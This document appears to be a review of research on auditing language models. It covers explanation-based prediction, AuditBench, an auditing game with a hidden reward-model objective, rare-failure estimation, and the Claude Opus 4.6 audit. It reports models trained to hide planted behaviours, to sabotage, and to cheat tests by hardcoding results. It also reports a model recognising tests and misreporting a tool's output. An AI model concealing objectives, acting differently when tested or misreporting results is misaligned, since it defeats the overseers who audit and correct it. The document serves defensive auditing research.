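Studies of models newer than GPT-4 have mostly used other language models to make the predictions. In Mayne and colleagues' tests of 18 models, self-explanations eliminated between 6% of prediction errors (on moral dilemmas) and 43% (on diabetes diagnoses). In *Would this change your answer?*, however, five predicting models gained nothing from the explanations of two Qwen models. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

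### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Language models make predictions much more cheaply than people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another from its explanations, and uses the predicting model's accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. It justifies this with earlier work that found that the two are positively correlated.

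Some evidence supports this view. Chen and colleagues found that, on general knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much (0.49) as people agreed with each other (0.50), on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the task was to decide what an explanation implied, under fairly strict rules. When Hong and Roth's volunteers simply predicted the model's answer, a language model matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

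Explanations also helped Hong and Roth's judge models more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and about 31 for the weaker one, compared with two for people. The comparison is not exact, since the judges' averages cover explanations from three models and the judges could decline to guess. Still, anyone who had tested only the judges would have greatly overestimated the benefit to people.

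A language model can also succeed without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose the test cases so that the classifier got half of them wrong. Always giving the correct label would therefore score 50%. The predicting models scored above 70% on several data sets when given only the names of the categories, with no examples or explanations. To score that high, they must have matched the classifier on at least 40% of its mistakes.

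Good and bad explanations could therefore get the same score. In one test, a classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described its concept of a dentist with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with words like "professor" and "scholarship", which counted against that category. The predicting model's average score was 71.2% with either.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0" makes the predicting model learn what they mean, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing the name. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation whose only content was that Class 0 meant "surgeon", and it scored higher than every real method. They recommend including such a fake in every test of this kind, using more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, and trying several predicting models.

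Inverted prompts would add another difficulty. Evil twins, the garbled prompts that reproduce the effect of ordinary ones, often work on several language models, so a judge model might learn something from a garbled prompt that no person could read. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about a model's weights, which determine its behaviour completely but don't help a human reader. A language model could usefully filter out poor explanations before a study with people, but its score can't show that people understand the rest.

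### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how well people predict a language model after seeing prompts found by inverting it. The closest evidence comes from the image experiments and from tests in which one language model interpreted text generated from another's activations. It is therefore unknown whether samples from a posterior over prompts would help people predict a model.

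Such a study would be fairly simple to run with the medical chatbot. One group would read prompts from inversion that lead to the dangerous advice. Another would read ordinary customers' prompts that also lead to it, since photographs were a surprisingly strong competitor to synthetic images. A third would see no examples. Everyone would then estimate how often the chatbot gives the advice in response to each of a set of new prompts, and how confident they are. Asking for a frequency avoids having to predict a free-text response word for word. (For cases where the exact response matters, Chen and colleagues suggest having people pick it out from among fakes.)

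Some readers should also see similar prompts that get safe advice. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people tended to do better when they saw images that activated the feature map weakly alongside images that activated it strongly. The new prompts should include some that mention a missed dose but not the drug, to test whether readers have identified the right cause.

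## Audits of language models and the limits of searching inputs

Developers audit language models for unwanted behaviour before release. An auditor inside the company can prompt the model, read its activations and search its training data. In one such audit, all three methods helped explain an odd behaviour.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one example from the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model, a distressed user wrote at 3 a.m. that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

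Signs of Russian appeared in the model's activations well before the word "vodka", the obvious explanation for the output. At the word "next", a tool that describes activations in words produced "the text opens with Russian", and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active. At "sitting", the tool described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. An activation depends only on the text up to that point, so "vodka" cannot have caused these readings.

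Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. Descriptions from their natural language autoencoder (NLA) named the right language long before the model wrote in it, and rarely named other foreign languages.

The word "vodka" might have contributed to the reply, so the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The model still answered in Russian, which ruled out "vodka" as a necessary cause, at least for this prompt. The change did not test whether the model was reacting to signs of translation.

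Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a mistake in the training data because the model seemed so fixed on the user's supposed native language. If someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, the model could have learned to guess the user's "real" language and reply in it. They later found examples like this, which strongly supports their explanation, although retraining the model without those examples would test it more directly.

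An investigator could have found part of the explanation by searching inputs alone. Anyone able to run the model could have tried "champagne". Collecting more prompts that led to Russian might have shown that many of them read like translations, and rewriting them in more natural English would have tested whether the phrasing caused the switch. But no collection of prompts could have confirmed that the faulty examples existed. Chowdhury and colleagues had prompts that caused a similar switch to Russian in a DeepSeek model but could not explain why.

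The activations may not have been essential either. The behaviour itself might have led an investigator with the training data to search it for English prompts with non-English responses, though the readings made that search easier to think of.

### The search for a hidden objective

For an auditing game in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a study of reward models, which score responses during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover the objective behind the odd behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models.

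*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded. The successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result therefore does not separate the value of access to the weights from the value of access to the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the data crucial to earlier successes.

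Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the game with AI agents as auditors. Without access to the training data, the agents found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time when they had an NLA, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and then read NLA descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

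The NLA mainly helped the agents connect odd behaviours to the objective. It did not significantly increase how many they found. Prompts can reveal that the model adds chocolate to recipes, but the recipes may look the same whether the model has simply learned to favour chocolate or has learned that reward models favour it.

Even with an NLA, the agents failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but favours the NLA. The NLA also started as a copy of the audited model, so it had indirectly learned from the invented documents.

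### Querying a model or reading its activations

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

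Three of the tools changed how the agent could query the model. Text completion had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling had it write the user's next message, and prefilling let the agent write the beginning of the model's response. Each tool also had an automated version, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
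|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, not automated | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that read or changed activations performed worse than the best querying tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

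One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An agent that only chatted with the model rarely noticed this behaviour, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When the agent used automated user sampling, the model generated messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model had in effect generated the input that triggered its behaviour, much as backdoored models output their triggers when Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner was used on them.

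How much an auditing tool helps depends on how the model acquired the behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded at least 82% of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because it has them continue similar documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same tool. The benchmark also did not include NLAs, and it rewarded agents for identifying a behaviour, whereas Marks and colleagues' game required finding its cause.

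Audits are more successful when the model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of two harmless models.

### What a failed search rules out

Suppose an auditor draws 100,000 prompts at random from those the medical chatbot receives, and none leads to dangerous advice. If a fraction p of all such prompts lead to dangerous advice, the probability of this clean result is

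(1 − p)^100,000

The probability of finding no failures is 5% when p is about 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. At any higher rate, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3 in 100,000 is a 95% upper confidence bound on p. At that rate, a billion similar prompts would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers. The true number might be zero, but the test cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would require about three billion tests without a failure.

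This calculation applies only if the prompts are independent random samples of real use. An investigator model or a gradient search does not choose prompts that way, so its failure to find a prompt that works gives no comparable bound. It may try 100,000 variations of one idea and never reach another kind of prompt that would have worked, and for some planted backdoors no efficient search can succeed.

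An auditor could instead measure how often a method finds behaviours that researchers have planted. For example, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports an agent that found 7 of 10. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% estimate that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the method finds such behaviours 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm, an audit that finds nothing lowers the estimate to about 3%. But the average success rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench* was only 22%, which would lower the estimate only to about 8%. The auditor also has to assume that real hidden behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones.

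### Estimating behaviours too rare to observe

Some methods try to estimate the rate of a behaviour that random testing would almost never reveal. This rate is the denominator in Bayes' rule.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference from the ordinary distribution p:

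failure rate = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) × F(x)]

F(x) is 1 if input x causes the failure and 0 if it does not. For example, suppose one prompt in a million asks the medical chatbot about a certain pair of drugs, and half of those prompts lead to dangerous advice. The auditor tests 1,000 prompts, half of them about the pair, and about 250 lead to dangerous advice. Prompts about the pair are 500,000 times as common in this sample as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000. The estimated rate is 250 / (1,000 × 500,000), or 5 in 10 million, which matches the true rate.

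Any search for inputs can provide such an estimate if the auditor can calculate p(x)/q(x), but the estimate leaves out failures that the search misses. Suppose another pair of drugs, mentioned in one prompt in 100,000, always leads to dangerous advice. An auditor who didn't know about it would almost certainly miss it in a sample of 1,000, and the true failure rate would be 21 times the estimate.

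The second approach estimates the probability of a rare output without needing to find an input that produces it. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits each final activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the rare output and one containing everything else. It then combines the first part of each activation with the second part of every other, so 65,000 activations give over four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the output.

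Suppose, for simplicity, that the output appears when the two parts add up to more than 10. If one input has a first part of 6 and another has a second part of 5, combining them gives 11, even if no tested input exceeded 10. But the method assumes the two parts vary independently. If no real input can have both a first part of 6 and a second part of 5, the method has counted an impossible case.

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on language models with one to four layers. The behaviour they studied was choosing one particular token as the most likely next token, which happened at rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured those rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better than the other. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling would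 fail on a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function, because finding an input that produces a given output would be infeasible. The output's probability would still be easy to estimate by treating the scrambled result as random.

However, importance sampling often produced an estimate of exactly zero, and before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted all of them using the known true rates, which an auditor would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest outputs, while recombining activations tended to overestimate.

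Parulekar and Liu's method also works with activations. It breaks a rare event into more common steps, so a one-in-a-million event might become six steps with a probability of one in ten each. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the output and makes new variations of them. Its estimates had less overall bias, but their errors varied more across tokens. The older recombination method was the better choice when underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they may be for a catastrophic failure.

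In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use larger models and more realistic behaviours. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a bad response, even if the model's usual response is harmless. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

When Jones and colleagues plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts, the trend is roughly a straight line. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60, for 100,000. In practice, they fit the line to the ten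 highest probabilities in the test set.

For requests about hazardous substances, 72% of the forecasts of the most dangerous prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. About a third of the forecasts were underestimates, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts and assumed that later prompts would come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model would violate that assumption.

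Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of a billion prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful response, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful response. In such a case, identifying the inputs that can produce the behaviour is unhelpful, because every prompt has the same tiny chance of producing it.

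### Long conversations

Wu and Hilton's inputs were at most 34 tokens long, and SODA, which searches for exact prompts, rarely recovered prompts of even ten tokens. A real conversation can contain thousands of tokens, and the model writes about half of them. Someone searching for a conversation that leads to dangerous advice can freely choose only the user's messages, because the model's replies have to be ones it would actually give.

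Some behaviours appear only over several turns. As a conversation went on, one *AuditBench* model became more enthusiastic and another became more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Petri, which conducts multi-turn conversations, helped the agent find some behaviours that single questions reveal inconsistently. The agent discovered that a model deferred to users even when they were wrong in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But it discovered another model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them, because it relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions of its own.

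Long conversations are also a problem for tools that read activations. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens about each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. The auditor then has to choose which parts to read and may choose the wrong ones.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The auditor's prompts then differ from real prompts in a way that affects the result, so even a very large number of tests that find no problems is weak evidence of how the model behaves with customers.

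Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also recognise one without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while programming, the model never mentioned being tested, but Anthropic found signs that it suspected a test in NLA descriptions for 16% of the transcripts. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

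Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any one of them mentioned an evaluation, so these percentages do not estimate how often the model recognised a test. On one test, this method counted fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, the percentage fell or stayed the same on every test, as expected, though some of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

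Whether a model recognises a test matters less than whether that recognition changes its behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. An auditor without access to activations could compare the model's behaviour on artificial and realistic versions of the same prompt, but could not be sure that the realistic version was realistic enough.

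### The same behaviour for different reasons

During the same audit, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one case, the auditors asked it to solve an arithmetic problem using a program they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported that the program had returned 491.

The model might have been covering up the discrepancy, or it might have worked out the answer itself and repeated it. Editing the prompt would not easily distinguish these explanations. If the auditors made the problem too hard for the model to solve alone, it would have no answer to repeat, but it would also be unable to detect that the program was wrong.

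The auditors' first look inside the model was misleading because it found active features related to deception. They then traced which features influenced the answer and found that the model had computed 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the program's 492. The deception features became active only after the model had written the answer, which suggests that it registered the discrepancy afterwards instead of planning to deceive. This order of events distinguished the two explanations, and it was not visible in the prompt or the response.

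### How much access auditors need

Outside auditors often have only black-box access, so they can query a model and see its outputs but not its internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that they need more. Access to a model's weights and activations lets auditors carry out stronger attacks, use interpretability tools and retrain the model to see what it is capable of. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game that supports this view, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

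*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and emphasises that it provides concrete evidence about the system, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true of the prompts the auditor tries, but may not be true of similar prompts from customers if the model recognises tests.

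Other researchers doubt that access to a model's internals would provide much assurance. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI. *AuditBench* partly supports this view, since the tools that used activations often helped the agent little or made it worse.

Different kinds of access helped with different tasks in these audits. Varied queries worked best for finding behaviours in *AuditBench*. Activations helped to identify the objective in the auditing game and to explain the misreported result. Training data helped to confirm the origin of the Russian replies, but auditors with only a model's weights would not have had that data.

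Finding nothing suspicious inside a model is also weak evidence of safety, for much the same reason as a failed search for prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model might contain information that an NLA cannot put into words, such as a backdoor's trigger. The results also depend on which layer the NLA reads. In the model with the hidden objective, an NLA that read activations from just before the middle layer mentioned reward models. An NLA that read activations from two-thirds of the way through described some of the odd preferences but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor with only the second NLA could easily have missed the objective.
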